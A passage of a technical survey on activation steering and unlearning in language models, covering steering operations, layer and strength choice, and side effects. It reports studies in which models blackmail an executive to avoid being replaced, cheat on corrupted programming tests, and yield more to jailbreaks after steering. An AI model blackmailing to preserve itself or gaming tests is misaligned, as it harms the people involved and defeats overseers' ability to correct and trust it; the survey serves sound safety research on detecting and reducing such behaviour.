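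*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves hazardous knowledge to a known place before deleting it, which avoids the problem of finding where it is stored. The method uses mixture-of-experts models, which have many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and send each token through only a few. It gathers the hazardous knowledge into particular experts, deletes them, and then applies RMU lightly to the rest of the model. In all six settings tested, scores on hazardous questions were within 5 points of the lowest score from any usable competing method. Accuracy on neighbouring subjects also fell. With Gemma 4 and biology, it was 59.8%, almost the same as the 60.4% after RMU alone. Since two such different methods did about the same harm to neighbouring subjects, part of the cause may be that hazardous and harmless knowledge overlap.

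A developer can also leave the material out of the training data. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) found this effective and selective in protein models, though the effect may not last once others can train the model further.

Even complete removal would have limits. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) argues that a model may be able to rebuild a dangerous capability from harmless knowledge that it needs for other purposes. It describes privacy as the most promising use of unlearning, because the target is a particular set of records. It also argues that removing selected pieces of knowledge cannot reliably correct a model's values, because those values depend on the model's broader knowledge and abilities.

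## Steering activations: which operation and how strong

A researcher can steer a model in one conversation, or on one token, and then stop. Steering also involves more choices than editing weights does, because the researcher has to pick an operation, a layer, the tokens to change and a strength. A direction that controls a behaviour well under one combination can make the model produce gibberish under another.

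### Five ways to move an activation

For a direction $v$ of length 1, the projection $p = h\cdot v$ measures how far an activation $h$ extends along $v$. The usual steering operations move $h$ along $v$, but by different amounts. The table shows how each operation changes the projections of three tokens that start at −1, 2 and 6.

| Operation | New activation | −1, 2 and 6 become | When to choose it |
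|---|---|---|---|
| Add (here $a=-2$) | $h + av$ | −3, 0, 4 | The model should show more or less of a trait throughout |
| Remove | $h - pv$ | 0, 0, 0 | The direction should have no influence at all |
| Clamp (here to $c=2$) | $h + (c-p)v$ | 2, 2, 2 | The aim is to see what one feature does |
| Cap (here at $\tau=3$) | $h - \max(0,\,p-\tau)\,v$ | −1, 2, 3 | Only unusually high values cause trouble |
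| Floor (here at $\tau=1$) | $h + \max(0,\,\tau-p)\,v$ | 1, 2, 6 | Only unusually low values cause trouble |

Addition works whether or not the trait is already present, so it is the natural way to produce something the model would not otherwise write. But it also shifts tokens that needed no change.

Removal always sets the projection to zero, so there is no strength to choose. In 2024, Arditi and others used it to control whether models refuse requests. But zero is only neutral if projections are normally close to zero. If they are usually around 50, removal shifts every token's activation by about 50.

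Removing a direction can also seem to work when it has only broken the model. The LessWrong post *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* tests whether Google's Gemma 3 12B will blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The post identifies a direction that separates the runs that end in blackmail from those that don't. Removing it from all 48 layers cut the blackmail rate from 67% to zero, but all 15 replies consisted of the same few junk tokens. Removing random directions also broke the model in three of five attempts, so the collapse may have had little to do with this particular direction.

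Researchers mostly use clamping on features from a sparse autoencoder. Clamping a feature to $c$ changes $h$ to $h + (c-f)\,d$, where $f$ is the feature's activation and $d$ is its direction from the dictionary. This erases differences in the feature's activation between tokens, which helps explain why Claude brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in nearly every reply while Templeton and colleagues clamped that feature.

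### Keeping activations in their normal range

Caps and floors change an activation only when its projection is outside the normal range. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) developed this method in *The Assistant Axis* to keep chatbots in character. They had three open models play 275 roles, such as reviewer, bard and ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. They subtracted the average over all roles from the average for the model's default replies. The resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, measures how close a model is to its usual persona.

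Models drifted away from the Assistant when users confided in them about emotional problems or pressed them about their own consciousness. The further a role took a model from the Assistant, the more often it then answered a harmful question, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Prompts to play an angel or a demon moved the model about equally far, but the demon gave more harmful answers, so the axis doesn't measure harm itself.

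Lu and colleagues call their operation activation capping, but it is the floor in the table, since the problem here is low projections. To set $\tau$, they collected projections from 912,000 replies and compared four thresholds. The 25th percentile, which is roughly the average projection for Assistant replies, best balanced preventing harm and preserving ability. They had to apply the floor at several neighbouring layers at once to get a useful effect.

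With the best settings, harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, and scores on four benchmarks (instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence) did not drop. Lu and colleagues chose these settings using the same measures they report, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new prompts. They also replayed whole conversations. In one, the unsteered model told a user who believed they had awakened it, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind." With the floor in place, the model responded more cautiously and didn't reinforce the delusion.

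The normal range of activations depends on the texts used to measure it. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) tested the English thresholds for Qwen3-32B in 30 other languages. The model's average default activation fell below the English threshold in all 30, and furthest below in languages with little text on the web. A floor that does not change the average English reply would therefore change ordinary replies in Swahili. Yoo, Rozen and Harris suggest setting separate thresholds for each language.

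*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) compared capping with addition. The researchers gave Qwen3.5-27B programming tasks with corrupted tests that it could pass only by cheating. It cheated on 27% of them and solved 75% of the original, uncorrupted versions. To find a direction for cheating, they contrasted passages where the model settled on a cheat with passages where it declined one. Projections onto this direction seemed to fluctuate just before a cheat, which suggested capping the peaks and leaving other values unchanged.

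Capping reduced cheating to 3% or less, with no significant change in the share of ordinary tasks solved. Adding a vector found by optimisation did better, with no cheating and 82% of the ordinary tasks solved, so the operation that disturbs activations least isn't always the best one. (Written principles in the prompt reduced cheating to 2%.) When Meek and colleagues moved from programming to other kinds of question, the projections had a different distribution, and they used 91 of their 400 new examples to choose new thresholds and strengths.

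### Steering only the tokens that need it

A cap uses the same direction to detect a trait and to change it, although the best direction for detection is often a poor one for steering. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, separate the two jobs. Their method, DSAS, can use any steering operation $T$ and mixes its result with the original activation:

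$$h' = (1-g)\,h + g\,T(h) \qquad g = \sigma(w\cdot h + b)$$

The gate $g$ is a probe. If $T$ adds $av$, the formula simplifies to $h' = h + g\,a\,v$. With $a = 10$, the edit adds $9v$ to a token's activation when the gate outputs 0.9, and $0.5v$ when it outputs 0.05.

A gate against toxic language was trained on 32 toxic sentences and 32 harmless ones. Individual tokens had no labels, and a toxic sentence may begin with harmless words, so the activations were averaged over each sentence. The averages were then reduced to five dimensions, because a probe can separate the two groups by chance when it has thousands of dimensions and so few examples. Training produces one gate per layer.

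They varied the overall strength and compared the lowest toxicity each method could reach without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by more than 3%. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model. The unsteered Qwen 2.5 7B scored 29.4% for toxicity. Plain addition reduced this to 14.2% and gated addition to 9.8%.

The gate's benefit is clearest on text that needs no steering. In a demonstration, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues steered a model away from bananas and gave it the beginning of a fairy tale about an old man and his sons. With plain addition, the model started writing about programming. With the gate, it continued the tale, even at twice the overall strength. On a prompt about a monkey eating bananas, the gated model avoided bananas but drifted into nonsense about numbered files. The gate limits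 which tokens are steered, but steering can still damage the text at those tokens as much as plain addition does.

The method also depends on the probe being able to distinguish the two groups. Otherwise, the probe outputs about 0.5 for every token, and the method steers every token at about half strength.

### Choosing the layer and the tokens

Researchers usually start by steering in the middle of the model or somewhat later. By then, the model has processed what the words mean, and enough layers remain to act on a change. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compared vectors for 20 emotions at four depths of a 24-layer model. The vectors were almost identical at layers 6 and 24, with average cosines of 0.96 and 0.93. The emotions were easiest to tell apart at layer 12, where the average was 0.36.

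The best depth varies between models, however. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 171 emotions at nearly every layer of two open models and measured how well the main axis of variation among these vectors correlated with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. In Apertus-8B, which has 32 layers, there was almost no correlation in the first half, but it rose above 0.6 by layer 21. In Gemma-4-E4B, which has 42 layers, the correlation was strong in the early layers, but with one of the two sets of stories they used, it collapsed around layer 18. A rule such as "go two-thirds of the way up" would suit Apertus much better than Gemma.

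These comparisons show where a trait is easy to read, which may not be where it is easy to change. The blackmail direction in Gemma 3 12B was most readable around layer 19. Subtracting it at three layers lowered the blackmail rate from 67% to between 53% and 60%, a drop within the noise. So layers need to be chosen by testing steering itself. Lu and colleagues tried many groups of adjacent layers, of varying depth and width, and scored each for harm and ability. The best were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, somewhat later than the middle.

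Which tokens to steer depends on what the researcher wants to change. Lu and colleagues steered every token because a persona should hold throughout a conversation. Meek and colleagues steered only the model's reasoning tokens, where it decides to cheat. To change how a model responds to one item in a list, a researcher can steer only the tokens that describe that item.

### How hard to push

The coefficient $a$ means little without knowing how long the activations are. The length varies between models, and between layers of the same model, so researchers usually state a relative strength $s$:

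$$a = s \times \text{average length of } h \text{ at that layer}$$

If activations have an average length of 100, a strength of 0.5 adds a vector of length 50. Small strengths add up when many layers are steered. Jeong steered at every layer with strengths from 0.005 to 0.05. A strength of 0.02 at each of GPT-2's 12 layers adds up to about 0.24, if the residual stream's length stays the same.

The effect can also change abruptly with strength. When Jeong steered GPT-2 from aggression towards calm, doubling the strength from 0.01 to 0.02 cut the probability of anger, as judged by a separate classifier, from 0.945 to 0.041. Someone who had tested only 0.005 and 0.01 would have concluded that the vector did nothing. The weakest strength that works is usually the one to use, and a test at 0.05 alone would have missed it.

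Text quality has to go on the same plot, because a model's output also stops being angry when it turns into nonsense. Perplexity is the usual measure, but it can rise or fall as text gets worse. In one Llama model, it rose from 15 at the weakest strength to 1,870 at the strongest as the text became incoherent. In a small Gemma model, it fell from 61 to 20, which looks like an improvement, but the model was repeating itself, and repetitive text is easy to predict. So a person or another model also has to check a sample of the text.

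A good sweep tests positive and negative strengths in small steps and records the behaviour and the text quality at each one. It also tests random vectors of the same length for comparison. The researcher can then discard any strength if another gives at least as much of the effect with better text. The best of many settings will look better than it is, so the researcher should measure the final result on prompts that were not used to choose the setting.

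### Angle and length

Adding a vector to an activation changes the activation's direction and usually makes it longer. If an activation of length 100 is at right angles to $v$, adding 100 along $v$ raises its cosine with $v$ from 0 to 0.71 and its length to 141. Adding another 100 raises the cosine only to 0.89, while the length grows to 224. As the strength increases, each further addition turns the activation less and mostly makes it longer.

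Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated the two effects in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Let $r$ be the length of $h$, and let $w$ be the direction, of length 1, of whatever is left of $h$ after removing $v$. Then

$$h' = \beta\, r\left(\gamma\, v + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\; w\right)$$

has cosine $\gamma$ with $v$ and $\beta$ times its original length. With $\beta = 1$ the activation only rotates. They compared this operation, with and without a change of length, with four others:

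- adding a fixed amount;
- adding a fixed amount and then restoring the original length;
- rotating by a fixed angle;
- adding whatever each token needs to reach a cosine of $\gamma$.

The angle of the activations carried almost all the information about the traits studied (truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity). Probes did about as well on activations rescaled to length 1 as on the originals, while probes given only the length did little better than chance.

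Activation length still affected text quality. At a strong setting, $\gamma = 0.7$, making the activation 20% longer reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed the scores for the intended trait by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. Some methods rotate activations without changing their length to protect text quality, but at high strengths increasing the length worked better.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a strong push at fixed length shrinks other information. At $\gamma = 0.7$, everything except the steered trait falls to 71% of its size if the activation started at right angles to $v$. But lengthening the whole vector doesn't change the proportions, and most transformers rescale the stream before each block, so the next block receives much the same input either way. The extra length may instead protect the text from later layers' reactions to an unusual input, because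 those layers add their own vectors to the stream and a given addition turns a long activation less than a short one.

Neither explanation accounts for all the results. When every token got the same fixed addition, restoring the activations' original length made little difference. The study also steered at only one layer per model, three-quarters of the way up. Still, it gives a reason to report the cosine and the change in length along with the coefficient, because one coefficient can turn different tokens' activations by very different angles. In Llama and Qwen models, for example, the activation of a prompt's first token has an unusual length.

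### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In April 2026, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic applied many of these choices to a large commercial model in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They chose 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "desperate", and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character feels that emotion. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories, starting at the 50th token, when the emotion should be apparent, and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the directions along which activations varied most in neutral text. They stress that the vectors do not imply that the model feels anything.

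The study first tested whether the vectors affect the model's stated preferences. The researchers listed 64 activities, such as formatting data into tables or helping someone defraud the elderly, and asked the model to choose between two at a time. They used these choices to compute an Elo score for each activity, as in chess rankings. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high (correlation 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to score low (−0.74).

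Next, they steered at a strength of 0.5 in the middle layers, only on the tokens describing half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a gain of 212 raises an activity's chance of being chosen over an equally rated one from 50% to about 77%.

Across 35 vectors, the correlation measured without steering predicted the effect of steering, with $r = 0.85$. This is a much better match between reading and intervening than Hase and colleagues found for facts. However, the emotion vectors differ mainly in how pleasant the emotion is, so they are not 35 independent tests, and a single axis from pleasant to unpleasant could account for much of the result. The comparison also used only one steering strength, so it shows that the correlation can predict which vectors have larger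 effects, but it doesn't show how a vector's effect changes as the strength increases.

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the study, describes a blackmail test. The model works as an email assistant and learns that another system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose blackmail in 22% of runs. Steering with the "desperate" vector raised that rate, and steering with the "calm" vector lowered it. Jeong gives the rates as 72% with "desperate" and zero with "calm".

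Moderate steering with "anger" increased blackmail. Strong steering reduced it, but the model instead revealed the affair to the whole company, which left it with nothing to threaten. A researcher who counted only blackmail might have mistaken strong "anger" steering for a safety measure. Weakening the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail, so reducing an unpleasant emotion isn't always safe.

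The researchers also steered the model on programming tasks that it could complete only by cheating. Strengthening "desperate" and weakening "calm" increased cheating by about the same amount. Weakening "calm" filled the text with outbursts in capital letters, but when "desperate" was strengthened, the reasoning sometimes read as methodical, with no visible emotion. Fluent, sensible text is therefore poor evidence that a steering vector has had no effect, so a sweep has to measure what the model does.

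Other researchers have found similar vectors in open models. In van der Ben and colleagues' two models, the main axis of variation correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at up to 0.76 and 0.83, close to the 0.81 in Claude. Steering moved all nine of Jeong's small models in the expected direction, and a separate classifier agreed in 37 of 40 comparisons. In these models, unlike in Claude, opposite emotions did not have opposing vectors. Even the best-separated "happy" and "sad" vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.32.

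The closest independent test of the blackmail result is the LessWrong study of Gemma 3 12B. The study built a "desperate versus calm" direction from 20 pairs of sentences that described the same situation with different emotions, and added it at layer 16.

| Steering | Blackmail | Coherent replies |
|---|---|---|
| Calm, strength 2 | 0% | 73% |
| Calm, strength 1 | 13% | 100% |
| None | 67% | 100% |
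| Desperate, strength 1 | 80% | 80% |
| Desperate, strength 2 | 0% | 7% |
| Four random directions, strength 2 | 0% | 0% |

The calming effect looks real. At strength 1, it cut blackmail by about four-fifths, and every reply stayed coherent. At strength 2, most replies were still coherent, whereas random pushes of the same size made every reply incoherent. The evidence for "desperate" is much weaker. Each condition had only 15 to 20 runs, and with 15 runs, a rise from 67% to 80% is only two more cases of blackmail. At strength 2, the rate fell to zero only because the model could hardly write. Strength 1, where the best result occurred, also had no random comparison.

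The emotion direction has a cosine of about 0.75 with the blackmail direction that had failed to steer the same model. If effects added up, pushing along one direction should have produced much of the other's effect. The discrepancy may arise because the two experiments used different layers and scales, or because the effect depends on the part that the two directions don't share.

### Whether directions scale and add up

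When researchers turn a steering vector up or down, or combine several, they usually rely on the linear representation hypothesis. According to a 2024 note by Chris Olah of Anthropic, this hypothesis includes the claims that a concept present more strongly has a longer vector in the same direction, and that a combination of concepts is represented by the sum of their vectors. If this were true in general, someone who had tested a vector at one strength could predict roughly what it would do at another.

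The vectors that Hewitt found by optimisation are counterexamples to both parts. A single direction steers towards a different task, such as writing with negative sentiment, at each of four strengths. The sum of two vectors steers towards a task unrelated to either vector's own.

This can happen when neurons have thresholds. Suppose a neuron outputs nothing until its input passes zero, and its input on some text is −1.5. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ each add 1 to that input, neither activates the neuron alone, but together they bring the input to 0.5 and activate it. Similarly, a single vector can activate one neuron at strength 2 and another at strength 4, and the second may cancel the first's effect. A language model has many neurons, so an optimiser can make use of many thresholds.

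One objection to optimised vectors is that they may not be directions the model uses for concepts, which are what the hypothesis is about. A difference of means or a dictionary feature comes from activations on real text, whereas an optimised vector may put the model into a state that no text would produce.

Hewitt disagrees that averages and dictionary features are more natural than vectors found by gradient descent. The average of many activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is also odd, and it needn't resemble any activation the model computes. Gradient-descent vectors steer better while preserving text quality, which would be surprising if they had less to do with how the model works. Hewitt invites anyone who relies on the distinction to define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples.

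The reward-hacking experiments lend some support to each side. Meek and colleagues' optimised vector was the most effective, as Hewitt would expect, but it was harder to interpret than the difference of means. When they listed the words that each vector makes the model more likely to write, the difference of means gave "trick" and "disguise", while the optimised vector gave mostly digits and fragments.

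The anger result is also relevant to the argument, because that vector came from averages over stories rather than from optimisation. It isn't a clean counterexample, since an angry person might either blackmail someone or expose them publicly, and the vector may have represented more anger as its strength rose. But the kind of behaviour still changed, so someone who wants to control behaviour faces the same problem with a natural vector as with an optimised one.

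Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear. Smooth dose curves like the one for calm in Gemma 3 12B suggest that the linear hypothesis often works as an approximation over a limited range.

Even a vector that works as labelled may not be the one the model uses. If some direction $n$ has no effect on later layers, then $v$ and $v + n$ have exactly the same effect, so steering experiments cannot distinguish them. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) reports that adding perpendicular components to steering vectors left them almost as effective, in several models and for several traits. Similarly, the Assistant Axes that Yoo and colleagues extracted in other languages had an average cosine of only 0.74 with the English one. Yet when they steered models away from the Assistant in nine languages, using a language's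 own axis instead of the English one raised the rate of harmful answers by just 2.1 percentage points.

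## Measuring what else the intervention changed

A steering vector can change the intended behaviour by the intended amount and still make a model less safe. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered chatbots to refuse fewer harmless requests. The chatbots still refused most plainly harmful requests and did about as well as before on general tests, but jailbreaks worked on them much more often. Testing only plainly harmful requests and general performance would have made the steering look precise.

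### Where side effects come from

The simplest cause is overlap between directions. Suppose a researcher adds $a$ times a unit vector $v$ to an activation $h$, and another concept has the unit direction $f$. The activation's projection onto $f$ then changes by

$$(h + av)\cdot f - h\cdot f = a\,(v\cdot f)$$

where $v\cdot f$ is the cosine between the two directions. If the cosine is 0.3, a push of 8 moves the other concept by 8 × 0.3 = 2.4. If that concept's projection normally ranges from 0 to 3, the push covers most of the range, although nobody meant to touch it. (Weight edits spill over in a similar way, because the keys of different facts overlap.)

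Some overlap between concepts is unavoidable because a residual stream with 4,096 entries has room for only 4,096 perpendicular directions, while a large dictionary has millions of features. Two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so a push of 8 along one concept's direction would move the activation only about 0.13 along an unrelated concept's direction. But related concepts can overlap far more, as "happy" and "sad" did in Jeong's small models.

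Side effects can also arise when a part of the network has one clear meaning but several uses. For example, a feature for dangerous requests might contribute to refusals, warnings and a more formal tone. Choosing directions at right angles to each other doesn't prevent these side effects, because the intervention already changes only the intended concept, and the side effects come from how later layers use it.

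Finally, later layers may respond to activations that never occurred in training. For example, a neuron might output zero until its input reaches 10, when no training text ever raised that input above 6. The neuron never contributed to an answer, so training never corrected what it writes to the residual stream. Steering that adds 5 can raise the input to 11, and the neuron then starts to write something that may make no sense. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) suggests that steering may put a model into states that are extreme or "ungrammatical" for that model. This may also help explain why a behaviour can increase at one steering strength and decrease at a higher one.

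### From 29 features to 67 behaviours

Anthropic's study, published in October 2024, was an early attempt to measure such effects. It used the same model as the Golden Gate demonstration five months earlier. The researchers chose 29 features related to social bias and politics, and steered the model with each one at factors from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, accuracy on the general knowledge test MMLU changed little for any of the features. Outside that range, accuracy fell sharply, and at the extremes the model sometimes became unusable.

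Even within the usable range, the labels did not reliably predict the features' effects. Raising a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10%, but it also increased the age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration changed them by only 3.9%.

Broad effects can also be beneficial. Steering with a feature for multiple perspectives tended to reduce all nine kinds of social bias tested, including age bias by 17%, without lowering accuracy.

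Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) made the comparison more systematic in *SteeringSafety*. They steered three open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters towards answering harmful requests, away from hallucination or away from bias. Each time, they also measured all the other behaviours, including reasoning, honesty, moral judgement, political views and social behaviours such as flattery. They compared five common methods. Two remove a difference of means from the activations, one of them by shifting to a reference value instead of zero. The other three add a direction, taken either from a difference of means or from an axis along which activations vary most.

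Their measure of side effects, entanglement, covers the $n$ datasets that the steering was not meant to affect:

$$\text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d}\left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\right)^2}$$

If one score rises by 10 points and another falls by 10, the average change is 0, but the entanglement is 10. Improvements also count as side effects, which makes sense if the aim is to leave everything else unchanged.

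Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement below 2% in every case. Social behaviours and moral or political judgement changed most, by more than 10% in Llama 3.1 8B and around 5% in the other models. Steering towards harmful compliance also made models more sycophantic and more inclined to prolong conversations. The 2026 edition of *SteeringSafety*, which covers 18 datasets, reports that some social behaviours got worse by as much as 76%, and that commonsense morality fell by up to 26% when models were steered towards harmful compliance. Steering against hallucination shifted political views by 21% to the right in one model and 19% to the left in another. Many steering studies check only reasoning and general knowledge, which would have missed nearly all of these changes.

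In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affects the others in three open models. They steered at five strengths, all within the range where the text stayed coherent, and had another model score every reply from 1 to 4 on each behaviour. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant effect, so steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others. The median significant effect was small, at 0.20 to 0.25 points, but the strongest effects in one model exceeded a full point, and steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points.

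Ong and colleagues found that a single pattern, in which the model's replies become more elaborate or terser, accounted for about 64% of the variation in side effects. Someone steering a model should therefore check for this change early on. But about half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged when the researchers removed this pattern from the data, and safety-related behaviours fitted it differently in different model families.

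### Predicting side effects before steering

Ong and colleagues found that cosines between steering vectors predict side effects poorly, so testing only the behaviours whose vectors overlap works badly, although the linear example suggests this shortcut. The cosine explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several refinements explained 23%. A low cosine with the refusal direction was no evidence that refusal would stay the same, though people often take it as a sign that a vector is safe.

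Part of the reason is that the cosine between two vectors is the same whichever one is used to steer, while the side effects are not. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with a significant effect both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

Even linear layers can produce this pattern. Suppose behaviours A and B have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) at the layer where the researcher steers, so their cosine is 0. The next few layers turn (1, 0) into (1, 0.5) and (0, 1) into (−0.5, 1), after which the first entry determines A and the second determines B. Steering by 1 along A's direction then raises B by 0.5, while steering by 1 along B's direction lowers A by 0.5. The cosine at the steering layer doesn't predict either effect because it doesn't account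 for what the later layers do.

Ong and colleagues' forecasting method includes those layers in a simplified form. From ordinary, unsteered text, they fit a matrix $W$ that predicts activations four to five layers later, and a linear probe $r_j$ that reads each behaviour $j$ from those later activations. The forecast effect of steering vector $v_i$ on behaviour $j$ is

$$\hat{M}_{ij} = (Wv_i)\cdot r_j$$

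Among the 10% of pairs with the largest predicted effects, the forecast was right about whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases. Always guessing the more common direction was right in 50% to 58% of cases. The method uses fewer than 2,100 unsteered replies per model, compared with about 128,000 steered ones for the full measurements.

This is some evidence that knowing what happens between two layers helps predict an intervention's side effects, but the predictions aren't yet good enough to replace testing. Rank correlations between predicted and measured side effects were only 0.27 to 0.39, while repeated measurements agreed with each other at 0.79 to 0.91. The method was also worse at finding the largest effects than a list of the behaviours that usually change most, though making such a list requires steering experiments. The scores all come from a model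 acting as judge, and human raters reproduced its ordering on only four of 15 headline behaviours. The predictions could still help someone with limited time decide what to test first.

### General, control and robust specificity

Goyal and Daumé divide specificity into three kinds, according to what should stay the same when someone steers a model. They test all three in two experiments.

| Specificity | What should stay the same | Reducing over-refusal | Reducing hallucination |
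|---|---|---|---|
| General | Fluency and unrelated abilities | Fluency, general knowledge and mathematics | Fluency, general knowledge and mathematics |
| Control | Closely related behaviours | Refusing harmful requests | Answering correctly from memory |
| Robust | The same related behaviours under changed conditions | Refusing harmful requests that come with a jailbreak | Answering correctly from memory despite an irrelevant passage |

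Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, such as a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play, because it looks harmful. Goyal and Daumé compared five steering methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They chose steering strengths that made the models answer as many harmless requests and as few harmful ones as possible, and included examples of proper refusals when building the directions. The following table shows their scores, from 0 to 100, before and after steering by adding a difference of means.

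| Model | Harmless requests answered | General knowledge | Safety on harmful requests | Safety with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 → 92 | 55 → 48 | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84 → 94 | 62 → 59 | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 → 100 | 49 → 50 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63 → 81 | 29 → 29 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |

The models answered more harmless requests, as intended. Goyal and Daumé found no significant loss of general specificity except with one method on Qwen, although a test with 500 questions can easily miss a loss of a few points. Control specificity also held fairly well, falling by 7 to 10 points in the worst cases.

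All five methods failed on robust specificity, lowering the safety score under jailbreaks by 5 to 30 points on all four models. The smallest drop came from a method that had barely reduced over-refusal on the same model. Leaving out the examples of proper refusals made little difference, so including them had not protected the models against jailbreaks.

Goyal and Daumé looked for an explanation by plotting the activations in two dimensions. Harmful requests with a jailbreak lay much closer to harmless requests than ordinary harmful requests did. A direction that makes a model more willing to answer requests near the harmless ones will therefore also make it more willing to answer those with a jailbreak. A two-dimensional plot can't show how well the full activations separate the groups, but the explanation fits the results.

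The hallucination experiment concerned models that ignore a passage they are given. In one example, the passage says that Duke won the 1994 American college basketball championship, but the model has correctly learned that Arkansas did. Steering was meant to make the model answer from the passage. Steering with a difference of means raised the share of such answers from 35% to 52% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 55% to 80% in Qwen. Without a passage, accuracy hardly changed, falling from 49% to 48% in Llama and from 42% to 40% in Qwen.

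Then Goyal and Daumé added a passage on a related subject that did not answer the question, such as one about the 1996 championship. The models should have ignored it and answered from memory. Instead, accuracy fell from 46% to 25% in Llama and from 25% to 4% in Qwen. Every method lowered accuracy significantly, by 10 to 25 points.

This failure looks more like the intended effect in the wrong place than a separate side effect. Whenever the examples used to build the direction included a passage, following it was right. Those examples fit "use the passage" just as well as "use the passage if it answers the question", and researchers can only distinguish the two by testing irrelevant passages. So a label such as "faithfulness to context" can fit every example a researcher has looked at and still describe the direction too favorably.

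Steering can have larger side effects when only the language of the prompt changes. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) built steering interventions in English and tested them on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. With a difference of means on Gemma 2 2B, the intended concept increased by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 2 in English and by the same amount in the other languages, so a test of the concept alone would have shown no difference. But the loss of fluency on the same scale rose from 0.26 in English to 0.58 in the other languages, and the loss of relevance to the user's request rose from 0.27 to 0.61. Relevance fell more in the other languages than in English for 11 of the 13 methods compared.

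One could tune a vector's strength on jailbreaks or irrelevant passages before using it. Goyal and Daumé expect this to help with the cases included in the tuning, but warn that it may not help against new attacks.

### When a better score hides the wrong change

Even a score for the target behaviour can hide side effects, because it can improve for the wrong reason. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (2025) compared steering against social bias in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype. The aggregate scores did not show this difference.

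For example, suppose a model gives 40 stereotyped answers, 20 that go against the stereotype and 40 that are unrelated to it. The bias score is the share of stereotyped answers among those that take a side, which is 40 out of 60, or 67%. If steering turns 20 stereotyped answers into unrelated ones, the score falls to 20 out of 40, or 50%. It also falls to 50% if steering turns 20 unrelated answers into ones that go against the stereotype, even though all 40 stereotyped answers remain. Reporting the three counts separately would show which change occurred.

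The study suggests that fine-tuning concentrates activations in fewer directions, which makes unrelated behaviours harder to separate. If so, vectors tested on a pretrained model may be less precise on the chatbot built from it, which is usually the model people want to steer.

Averages can also hide rare failures. *The Rogue Scalpel* (2025) reports that steering models with random directions or harmless features raised their compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 1% and 13%. On the four-point scale that Ong and colleagues used, complete compliance in 1% of replies would move the average by at most 0.03, but the smallest effect their study could detect was 0.10 to 0.12. Some random directions could therefore be dangerous even though the study found that random directions hardly change the average score. When a behaviour should never happen, researchers need to count failures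 instead of averaging scores.

### Making the smallest change that works

The easiest precaution is to intervene less strongly. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models and found that stronger effects on the target generally came with larger side effects. At its best overall setting on the larger model, one of the most effective methods raised the concept score by 1.3 out of 2 but worsened 11 other measures by an average of 12% of their range. Some very weak interventions slightly improved other abilities. These gains disappeared or became losses when the researchers reversed the direction, so they also seem to come from overlap with other concepts.

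A researcher can also steer less often, as with the gated method for reducing toxicity. Siu and colleagues steered only when the input's activations met a condition. This generally reduced entanglement compared with unrestricted steering, without losing the intended effect. It worked poorly for bias, probably because the bias questions resembled ordinary instructions and triggered the steering too often. When they used conditional steering to reduce one kind of hallucination in Llama 3.1 8B, the model also became more biased and more willing to answer harmful requests.

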